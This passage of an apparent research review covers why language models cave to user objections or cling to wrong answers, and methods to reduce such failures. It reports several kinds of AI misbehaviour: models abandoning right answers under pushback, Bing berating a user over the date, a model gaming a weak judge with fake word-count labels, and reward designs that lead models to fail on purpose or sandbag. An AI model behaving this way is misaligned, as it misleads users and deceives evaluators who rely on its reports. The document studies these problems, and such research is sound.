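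Lee presents this as a rule that predicts the effect of a challenge, but for the questions used to measure the rates it is simple bookkeeping and can't fail. It would be a real prediction only if the rates stayed the same on new questions, and they don't. If Qwen3-4B's rates on MMLU held for ARC, where it started at 85.9%, then

$$\Delta = 0.141 \times 0.432 - 0.859 \times 0.136 \approx -0.056$$

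The rule predicts a loss of 5.6 points, but the model gained 3.9. It caved much less on the science questions, presumably because they were easier for it. To use the rule, a developer has to measure both rates on the kind of question users will ask.

The rule also assumes that the user challenges every answer. Most people object when something looks wrong to them, and a user who knows the subject will mostly object to errors. Suppose a user challenges all of Qwen3-4B's 340 wrong answers but only a tenth of its 660 right ones. If the model repairs and spoils challenged answers at the same rates as before, the challenges repair 147 answers and spoil only 9. The benefit of challenging therefore depends on the model's accuracy on the challenged answers, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. For someone who objects at random, a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair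 and more right ones to spoil.

### When the user brings an argument

A user who objects may also offer a wrong reason. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested seven models on questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU. They first had a model write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it the argument, described only as reasoning for another choice, and asked again. In a second version, they told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

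| Model | Cave rate, argument from no stated source | Cave rate, argument described as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Larger Qwen models caved less often than smaller ones, but this pattern did not hold across model families. Llama 3.3 70B caved almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. All seven models caved more often when told that the argument was their own. Longer arguments made the two smaller Qwen models cave significantly more often, but not GPT-5.1 or the other firmer models.

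When Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models one another's arguments, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in cave rates, while which model wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. Choosing the most effective argument for each question from all the models still raised cave rates by up to 23.6 points. A user who tries several arguments might therefore get a model to cave even if the first argument fails.

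The cave rates in *Who Flips?* are much higher than most of Lee's, but the models and procedures differ too much for a direct comparison. They also seem to conflict with the Arizona study, where most models agreed with false statements less often when the user argued than when the user repeated them. The arguments in *Who Flips?* were coherent cases for wrong answers to exam questions, while some of the Arizona statements were absurd and some of the messages were insults. A plausible argument about law or medicine is harder to answer than an angry message defending an absurd claim.

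Even a moderate cave rate can make an accurate model less accurate overall. GPT-5.1 answered at least 89% of the questions correctly, so it had at most 11 wrong answers per 100 to correct. If users challenged every answer with an argument that produced a 23.4% cave rate, GPT-5.1 would lose about 21 right answers per 100. It would then be less accurate even if it corrected every wrong answer.

*Who Flips?* challenged only right answers, so every argument in the study supported a wrong one. In ordinary use, some users have good arguments, and a model should yield to those. Qwen3.5-35B's low cave rate could therefore mean that it judges arguments well or that it ignores them. Applying the same method to wrong answers, with arguments for the right ones, would test whether models yield when they should. *Who Flips?* also cites a two-turn test by Saadat and Nemzer (2026) that separates justified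 revisions from unjustified ones, and *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) covers both robustness to persuasion and willingness to adapt.

The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes to make the comparison fair. Lee's results depended a lot on how much room a model had to write, so GPT-5.1 may not cave at the same 23.4% rate when people use it with reasoning switched on.

### Replies that agree and disagree at once

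A model's reply to a challenge may not make clear whether it has kept or changed its answer. On MMLU, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its full replies to Lee's challenge with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Someone who read only the first line would often think the model had changed its answer when it hadn't. GPT-4 similarly told consultants that their assessment was correct and then kept its own.

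*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measures such mixed messages in a slightly different situation, where the user believes something false and mentions it in passing. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts a student asked for search terms or study resources about the statement, and in others a professor asked for related academic papers. For comparison, they also asked the models directly whether the statement was true.

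The researchers labelled phrases within each reply, because a single label would hide any mix of reactions. A reply could refute the statement outright ("is false") or push back indirectly, for example by calling it an increasingly outdated simplification. It could also praise or confirm the statement. Gemini 3.5 Flash did most of the labelling, and native speakers checked its labels on a sample.

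Across all the requests for resources, 65.3% of the replies contained some pushback. Nearly half of those, or 29.4% of all replies, also praised or confirmed the statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two most often, in 60.1% of its replies.

Replies that both affirmed and corrected the user tended to affirm first, which made the correction easier to miss. Usually, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back refuted the user's statement outright, and in Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba most pushed back only indirectly. The models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. Most models corrected false statements more often when asked directly whether the statements were true, so lack of knowledge can't explain all the missing corrections. In the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 likewise rejected its own false claims when asked about them separately.

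The researchers then tested whether readers noticed the corrections. They recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading replies from the models. Each person saw one kind of reply: an outright refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. The researchers hid the study's purpose by presenting it as a test of the models' suggestions and asking people to list search terms they would use.

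Only outright refutations by the model reliably lowered English and German speakers' ratings of the false statement's accuracy. After indirect pushback, speakers of either language rated the statement inaccurate less than 29% of the time. After outright refutations, this rose to 46.7% in English and 43.8% in German, still less than half.

Length is probably part of the reason. Replies to requests for resources averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback. Even if the pushback is clear, a user looking for search terms may not read far enough to see it.

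Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed ratings in the right direction. This may reflect how people read indirect criticism, or it may be a fluke. If the 300 participants were divided evenly among three languages and four kinds of reply, each group had only 25 people. The Chinese speakers also reported more education than the others, so language isn't the only difference between the language groups.

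The participants were crowdworkers, who have an incentive to pay attention during studies. A student preparing for an exam might read the reply less closely, or might care more about the subject and notice the correction.

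## Why do models stand by answers they could know are wrong?

Language models often don't retract a wrong answer, even though they contradict it when asked about the same facts separately. Researchers can make small models retract far more or less often by changing internal activity associated with right and wrong answers. Some models are also less likely to change an earlier answer when they can see it in the conversation. Disputes about dates and recent events often also arise because the model's training data ended too early.

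### Mistakes a model has the facts to catch

Yang and Jia collected mistakes that a model could have caught with its own knowledge. They asked three small open-weight models to name someone who met certain conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. They kept the mistake only if the model's separate answers contradicted it, for example by giving Chicago. They also gave the models the name of a celebrity's parent, such as Joe Jackson, and asked them to name a child of that parent.

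The researchers then gave the model the original question again, with its own wrong answer as the start of the reply, and let it continue. Nobody objected to the answer, so the test measures whether a model retracts it on its own. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model retracted.

| Model | Questions about birthplace and profession | Questions about a celebrity's parent |
|---|---|---|
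| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, retracted 53% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions.

Naming a politician born in a given place is harder than recalling where a given politician was born, which helps explain the original mistakes. It doesn't explain why the models didn't correct them, because once the name was in the text, they only had to recall that politician's birthplace.

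Retraction rates depend a lot on small changes in wording. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B ended its sentence right after the name 74% of the time, so it usually wrote nothing that could be a retraction. When the researchers added "is" after the name to make the model continue, it retracted 57.4% of its wrong answers. Asking "Can you name...?" instead of "Name..." raised the original rate from 25.8% to 46.1%, while "Which...? Just name one" lowered it to 5.8%. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen and OLMo stopped after the name less than 6% of the time on the same questions and still retracted less often than Llama.

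### Does the model treat its mistake as true?

Yang and Jia studied how the mistakes a model retracts differ from the ones it stands by. They trained a probe on 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions, half of them right and half wrong, with no examples of retraction. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers a model would retract.

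Yang and Jia conclude that the probe detects the model's "belief" at that moment, which can contradict the facts the model gives when asked separately. On this account, a model that names Clinton treats the answer as right while it is writing. They also tried three measures of ordinary uncertainty, such as how often Llama gave the same name in five attempts. These predicted retraction far less well, and none scored above 0.533, where 0.5 is chance.

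The activity might reflect belief, or it might show that the model is about to write an objection, whatever led to it. The choice of answers may also have lowered the probe's score on truth, because the wrong answers came from the models themselves and so were already plausible to them, while some of the right ones came from a reference list.

Steering can test whether this activity affects what the model writes. At several layers, Yang and Jia took the average activity for right answers, $\bar h^+$, and subtracted the average for wrong answers, $\bar h^-$. They then shifted the model's activity $h$ along this direction at the last token of the name:

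$$h' = h \pm \alpha\,(\bar h^+ - \bar h^-)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Subtracting pushes the activity towards the pattern for wrong answers, and adding pushes it towards the pattern for right ones. Across the three models and both sets of questions, subtracting raised the share of wrong answers that the models retracted to between 70% and 93%, while adding cut it to less than 3%.

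The steered models also rejected right answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the birthplace questions, including a version trained to retract. The figures for right answers are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, given that the test had 601 right and 601 wrong answers.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 2.8% |
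| Steered towards "wrong" | 92.7% | 87.0% |
| Steered towards "right" | 0.7% | 0% |
| Trained to retract | 84.5% | 23.6% |

Steering towards "wrong" made Llama reject almost anything it had just written. This is good evidence that the activity affects retraction, but the steering barely improved how well the model separated answers it should retract from those it should keep.

After Yang and Jia trained the model to follow each name with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", it was much better at retracting wrong answers. Their original probe now separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately, and the original steering directions still worked. Training therefore seems to have made an existing signal more accurate, rather than adding a separate rule about when to retract. However, the trained Llama also rejected almost a quarter of its right answers. Yang, Zhang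 and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found a similar trade-off when they used prompts to change how models correct themselves.

Yang and Jia also tested how steering works. Later tokens draw on the name through attention, so steering could change either how strongly they attend to it or what information they take from it. The researchers copied each of these from a steered Llama into an unsteered one, with "is" added after the name. Copying the strength of attention raised retraction only from 57.4% to 59.4%, while copying the information raised it to 97.8%, about the same as full steering. The model's internal representation of the name therefore seems to indicate whether the answer is right, and this affects what the model writes next.

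The effect also occurs in mathematics. In one problem, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download, which then has to begin again. Llama wrote that 60% was left. When the researchers steered it towards "wrong" at that point, it added that the download had to start over, and solved the problem. Steering towards "wrong" led to the right answer in 37.8% of 188 problems that Llama had got wrong. Steering the other way did so in 17.6%, so part of the gain came from disturbing the calculation, and the remaining gain of about 20 points depended on the direction.

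Che and Li's earlier warning about extreme steering applies here too. Yang and Jia chose the smallest steering strength that worked on a few trial questions, but in Llama they applied it at nine layers, and a change in one layer carries over to the next, so the total shift may have been larger than any that occurs in ordinary use. The results also don't cover reasoning models.

### Attachment to a visible answer

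In an ordinary chat, a model's earlier answer stays in the context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of that answer by hiding it. They first asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak.

Gemma then received the question again with advice that supposedly came from another model. The adviser's accuracy, as stated in the prompt, ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the trials, and in the others the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

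Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. These averages include trials where the advice agreed or was blank, in which Gemma never changed a visible answer. When the advice disagreed, Gemma changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

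In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it otherwise always got right. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answers, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. It still kept about a quarter of the planted errors, though in some of those trials the adviser had endorsed the error.

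Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether models keep visible answers only because text in the context outweighs facts recalled from training. They invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so Gemma didn't have to recall them. Gemma was still more likely to keep its earlier answer when that answer was visible, changing it in 17.2% of trials, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden.

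Gemma's reluctance to change a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). This is strong evidence that Gemma responds differently to an answer presented as its own. It also fits Nikeghbal and colleagues' finding that models gave up right answers more often when told that the opposing argument was theirs. The same tendency can make a model harder or easier to persuade, depending on whether the answer or the opposing argument is presented as its own.

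GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones. The evidence for o1-preview is weaker, because the researchers tested it on only 150 questions in each condition.

### How one model can be stubborn and too easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with Bayes' rule, which gives the right amount to change one's mind in the light of new evidence. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer to a question with two options, and an adviser with accuracy $q$ disagrees. Its new confidence should be

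$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model should become 63% sure and keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far too readily when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Gemma should switch if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below |
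|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is striking because, on a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no more accurate than a coin toss, so the advice should have no effect.

On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. In the example above, that would lower the model's confidence from 80% to 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have, so a general tendency to overweight advice doesn't fully explain the effect of opposing advice.

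This is a fairly simple explanation of how one model can be both stubborn and too easily swayed. Gemma becomes too confident when its own answer is visible, and loses too much confidence when advice opposes that answer. Its confidence was 21 points too high when the answer was visible and the advice was blank, and 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and the advice opposed it. When the answer was visible and the advice opposed it, as when a user objects in a chat, the two errors partly cancelled and left its confidence 9 points too high.

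Despite these averages, Gemma can still be too stubborn about one answer and too quick to give up another when a user objects. Kumaran and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of these effects to Gemma's answers on SimpleQA questions, and it closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics questions. The pattern therefore isn't limited to questions about city latitudes, but this doesn't show where the two tendencies come from. The experiments also used multiple-choice questions and an adviser with a stated accuracy, whereas real users usually don't state their accuracy and may give reasons.

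### Repeating an action that has just failed

A wrong answer in the context might also lead to more errors simply because models tend to repeat text. AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, offer a way to test this. When an agent's command fails, the surrounding software usually adds the command and an error message to the context, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record made six small models more likely to repeat the command.

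The record contains both the text of the command and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan measured the probability of the command before the attempt, after a failure message, and after a neutral reply that acknowledged the command without saying whether it had worked. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{failure}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}}{p_{\text{before}}}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{failure}}}{p_{\text{neutral}}}}_{\text{error message}}$$

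Copying accounted for 83% of the increase. If the models had learned from the error message, the last term would have been strongly negative and outweighed the copying. The failed command's share of the probability among four possible commands rose from 6% to 54%.

In these tests, the error message itself made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool again. When the models had to repair faulty programs, Python's error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the failed code, but the tendency to copy had a much larger effect.

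Other variations suggest that the text of the command causes the repetition. Shortening the error message, adding detail to it, or telling the model not to repeat failed commands made almost no difference. Repetition became more likely when the error message quoted the command again or when the same command failed a second time. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

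Making a repeat more probable doesn't always produce one. When each model had to write its most probable text, the three SmolLM2 models repeated the failed command exactly in 27% to 43% of cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B did so in 3%, and the other two never did. Within each model family, the larger models were less affected. The largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about leading chatbots.

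An agent can also get stuck repeating a mistake when it has no record of the mistake to copy. Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B as an agent on 24 tasks. With the usual record of failures, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier ones. When the software deleted each failed attempt, the figure rose to 80%. Deleting the attempt restored the context that had produced the mistake, and because the model always chose its most probable action, it tended to make the same mistake again.

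In a chat, a user who writes that 1964 is wrong adds another copy of "1964" to the context, so copying might contribute to a repeated error there too. But copying can't explain Gemma's tendency to stick to its answers, which disappeared when the same visible answer was attributed to another model.

### When the user is right and the training data are old

When a user and a model disagree about the date or the news, the user may know something the model couldn't have learned in training. The best-known examples are single conversations, often chosen because they are funny, so they can't show how often such disputes happen.

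*Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots of a chat from February 2023. A user asked when the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. It then gave the current date as 12 February 2023 and claimed that this came before the release. When the user insisted that it was 2023, Bing suggested that the user's phone was faulty. It ended by telling the user to admit the mistake and apologise.

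Old training data may explain why Bing treated the film as unreleased, but it can't explain why Bing insisted that the year was 2022, because Bing had the right date. In Willison's account of the chat, Bing also confirmed the date when the user asked for it. The false claim about the year supported Bing's earlier statement about the film, so it looks more like the snowballing described earlier.

Gemini 3 is a better example of outdated knowledge. Andrej Karpathy tried the model in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its training data ended in 2024 and it initially had no internet connection. Gemini refused to accept that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the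 date. Once Gemini had live information, it apologised. It also described itself as suffering from "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Users can lie, and a model without internet access can't easily check a date. The larger fault was probably Gemini's starting assumption. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it's 2024, and a user who gives the right year 95% of the time says that it's 2025. By Bayes' rule, the model should still be

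$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 84\%$$

sure that it's 2024. But people start using a model months after its training data end, and often continue for a year or more. If the model allowed for this and began with only 20% confidence in 2024, the user's message should reduce that to about 1%. A model can therefore be stubborn about the date without any attachment to its earlier answers.

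Giving a model the date doesn't always solve the problem. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer reports that Gemini's standing instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but a summary of its reasoning still described the writer's news about AI as a "purely fictional scenario". *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes a similar mistake by an earlier model, which blamed a 2025 date on the user's computer clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

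Newer cases involve chatbots that can search the web. In January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and *Wired* asked several chatbots about it within hours. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen". Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

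*Wired* attributed the errors to outdated training data, which in ChatGPT's case ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question. It searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search.

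Both explanations are probably right. Outdated data supplied the false answer, and a search could have corrected it. But a single repeated question is weak evidence about the search system, because there was also far more coverage to find the second time.

ChatGPT and Perplexity made these mistakes in their first replies. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a longer dispute from the same week. Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize, and reports that it "doubles down" on a false claim about recent history.

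Models can make mistakes about dates for reasons other than old data. In January 2026, Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reported that Google's AI Overview, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had all denied that 2027 was next year. Claude gave the correct current date in the same reply, so it had the information it needed. It may have written "No" before working out the answer. Claude and ChatGPT then corrected themselves without any objection from the user, a kind of retraction that Yang and Jia found to be rare in small models.

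### Which explanations rest on experiments?

Yang and Jia's steering and Kumaran and colleagues' changes to the prompt both provide causal evidence, because each intervention changed the models' behaviour. Steering shows that an internal signal can determine whether a model retracts an answer, but it doesn't explain why the signal is often wrong. The experiments on Gemma show that seeing an answer presented as its own makes a model too confident in it.

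A model's attachment to its own answers may be one source of its false beliefs. Researchers could check this by applying Yang and Jia's probe to the same answer twice, once attributed to the model and once to another model. A shift in the signal towards "right" when the answer is attributed to the model itself would support this explanation.

The two studies' findings on confidence also seem to conflict. Gemma's initial confidence strongly predicted whether it would change its answer, but uncertainty hardly predicted retraction in Yang and Jia's tests. This may be because Gemma often received opposing advice, while nobody questioned the answers that Yang and Jia studied. Confidence may affect how a model responds to an objection but not whether it looks for errors on its own. The studies also measured confidence differently, so this is a guess.

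The evidence that outdated knowledge explains some of these errors is fairly direct, though it doesn't come from controlled experiments. Gemini accepted the date after it gained access to current information, and ChatGPT got the news about Maduro right when it searched. Outdated knowledge can't explain errors about facts that were settled before training, such as Hillary Clinton's birthplace.

The explanation for stubbornness with the least support is that training rewards models for sounding persuasive. The consultants who used GPT-4 saw polished defences of its recommendations, but a finished chatbot's behaviour doesn't show which part of its training produced it. The 2024 study that Naboulsi cites is more relevant because it found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators, but that finding isn't evidence about how models respond to objections.

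Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may instead make models give too much weight to criticism. Both suggestions could be true if raters like confident explanations but also like a chatbot to agree with them. To find out, researchers would need to challenge right and wrong answers from the same model before and after this training.

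## What reduces these failures?

Written rules can, in many cases, stop a model from making up a person's gender. Training can make a model decline questions it would probably get wrong, but it then gives fewer correct answers too. OpenAI has trained a model to report its own faults, but the method works least well when the model doesn't detect its mistake. Much of the advice for users is based on indirect evidence.

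### Rules about gender in 42 languages

In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails, or rules for how a model should refer to people, on meeting summaries in 42 languages and dialects. They wrote the guardrails by revising a style guide with ten native speakers of each language. A model summarised synthetic meeting transcripts with and without the guardrails. People judged the summaries in 27 of the languages, and the researchers also used a language model as a judge.

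The guardrails cut gender assumptions from 70% to 24% and gender mistakes from 26% to 14%. The average quality score rose from 1.7 to 1.8, so the summaries didn't get worse.

The 70% is probably too high for ordinary summaries. One of the prompts asked for the gender of every participant, which invites a model to guess. Some of the improvement may have come from stopping the model from answering a question that few users would ask.

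With the guardrails, gender mistakes became more common in Russian, Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian. In Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian, adjectives often show a person's gender, so a model has to reword whole sentences to avoid revealing it, which creates more chances to make a mistake. That can't explain the result for Hungarian, which has no grammatical gender and a single word for "he" and "she". A developer would need to check each language rather than rely on the average.

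In English, the singular "they" is an easy way to leave gender open, but many languages have no equivalent. The French plural pronouns, *ils* and *elles*, are also gendered. In German, *sie* means both "she" and "they". In Finnish, *hän* already refers to people of any gender, so a plural would only confuse readers about the number of people.

A rule that turned every pronoun into "they" would prevent invented genders, but even in English it would misgender people who have asked for a different pronoun, such as "she". It makes more sense to use the stated pronoun, and to leave the gender open only when nobody has stated one.

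### The price of fewer false answers

Developers can reduce confident errors by changing what training rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a false answer. This applies an open rubric's penalty of 1 to training, so answering scores higher on average than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

An example shows the drawback of such a penalty. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 70% on another 30 and 20% on the last 30, and its confidence estimates match these chances exactly.

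| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 84% |
| 3 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% |

A penalty of 1 removes 24 wrong answers and 6 right ones. Raising it to 3 removes another 9 wrong answers and another 21 right ones. A developer who trains with one fixed penalty has to make this choice for every user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raises this objection to earlier methods and proposes training that gives finer control over the confidence target.

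Models' estimates of whether they will answer correctly are imprecise, so they will also decline some questions they could have answered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. That is encouraging, but the experiments used questions whose answers a program could check, and ordinary requests often have no such answer.

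Another approach rewards accurate statements of confidence, and a badly chosen reward can teach a model to fail on purpose. Suppose the reward is

$$R = y - w(p-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ is the stated confidence, and $w$ is the weight on calibration. A model that has a chance $q$ of being right and states it honestly earns $q - wq(1-q)$ on average. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence earns exactly 0. With $w = 1$, honesty earns $q^2$, which is never less than 0. With $w = 2$, it earns $q(2q-1)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 0.12 points by trying, so giving a wrong answer on purpose pays better.

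*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this behaviour in small versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. Under rewards that models could increase by making deliberate errors, accuracy fell in all but one case. The models mostly failed by answering "I don't know", which the test counted as wrong. A reward designed to remove the incentive for deliberate errors didn't produce the behaviour. A developer who looked only at calibration could easily mistake the exploited reward for a success.

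### What search leaves unfixed

In OpenAI's tests, web search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2's responses that contained errors. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that OpenAI found errors in 5.8% of responses when the model could browse the web and 10.9% when it couldn't.

Some of the remaining errors occur because a model misreads a page or finds a bad one. Retrieval also doesn't make a model's confidence reliable. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied a model that answers from retrieved documents and measured an average gap of about 32 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The model gave many of its wrong answers with more than 80% confidence. It also declined some questions that it usually got right when it did answer, so rewarding more abstention would have made that problem worse.

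A chatbot may also answer without searching, as ChatGPT probably did when it denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, includes a test in which a task needs a search but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The improvement matters because an answer from memory can look just like one from the web.

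### Training a model to report its own faults

Search can supply a missing fact, but it doesn't make a model admit an error. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described an attempt to train a model directly to admit errors. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a user, a further message prompted it to write a **confession**, a separate report on that answer. In the report, the model listed the instructions its answer should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties.

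A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score had no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep its original reward and earn another by admitting it. Scoring the confession didn't require knowing in advance whether the answer had broken an instruction.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to get more reward than dishonest ones. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick, cheating gets more reward on average. But if a dishonest confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one gets more reward as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should accept it that often, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

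OpenAI tested this with a weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly missed the errors. An equally weak judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually reported nearly all of these failures.

Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of its faults that it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if it broke them in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it broke them in half.

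Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely to state plainly that it had failed when it had misbehaved. It made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because even before this training the model seldom confessed to things it hadn't done. Results got worse on one test, which measured whether a model deliberately did badly to avoid a stated consequence of scoring too well. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't state its motive.

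The main limit of confessions is that they can miss honest mistakes. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Many confident errors probably come from such confusion. If a chatbot wrongly gives 1964 as the date of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its internal activity represents the date as correct, its confession will probably report no error. That report is as hard to check as the answer itself, because it doesn't identify a possible mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model might honestly answer the questions its developers ask but not reveal faults they didn't think to ask about.

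Models can also invent confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on the outputs of other models that had deliberately planted faults, then asked the new models about their goals. A control model, whose teacher had no planted fault, still gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and collecting data. The details depended largely on the question.

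### Do admissions survive further training?

Later work suggests that a model can lose the habit of admitting failure while its other abilities stay about the same. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Qwen model on examples that included admissions of failure. They then rewarded it only for solving arithmetic puzzles that involved combining four numbers to reach a target. They repeated this second stage 20 times.

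The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The researchers also saved one model halfway through training and continued from there ten times, changing only the random draws. The ten versions admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. A developer comparing only puzzle scores would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

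To test whether the instability was specific to admissions, Feng and colleagues trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when. After further training, some models never used it and others used it 90% of the time. When a marker in each prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after further training. The instability therefore seems to affect behaviour that training leaves loosely specified. Confession training specifies honesty much more directly, so it may be more stable, but Feng and colleagues didn't test it.

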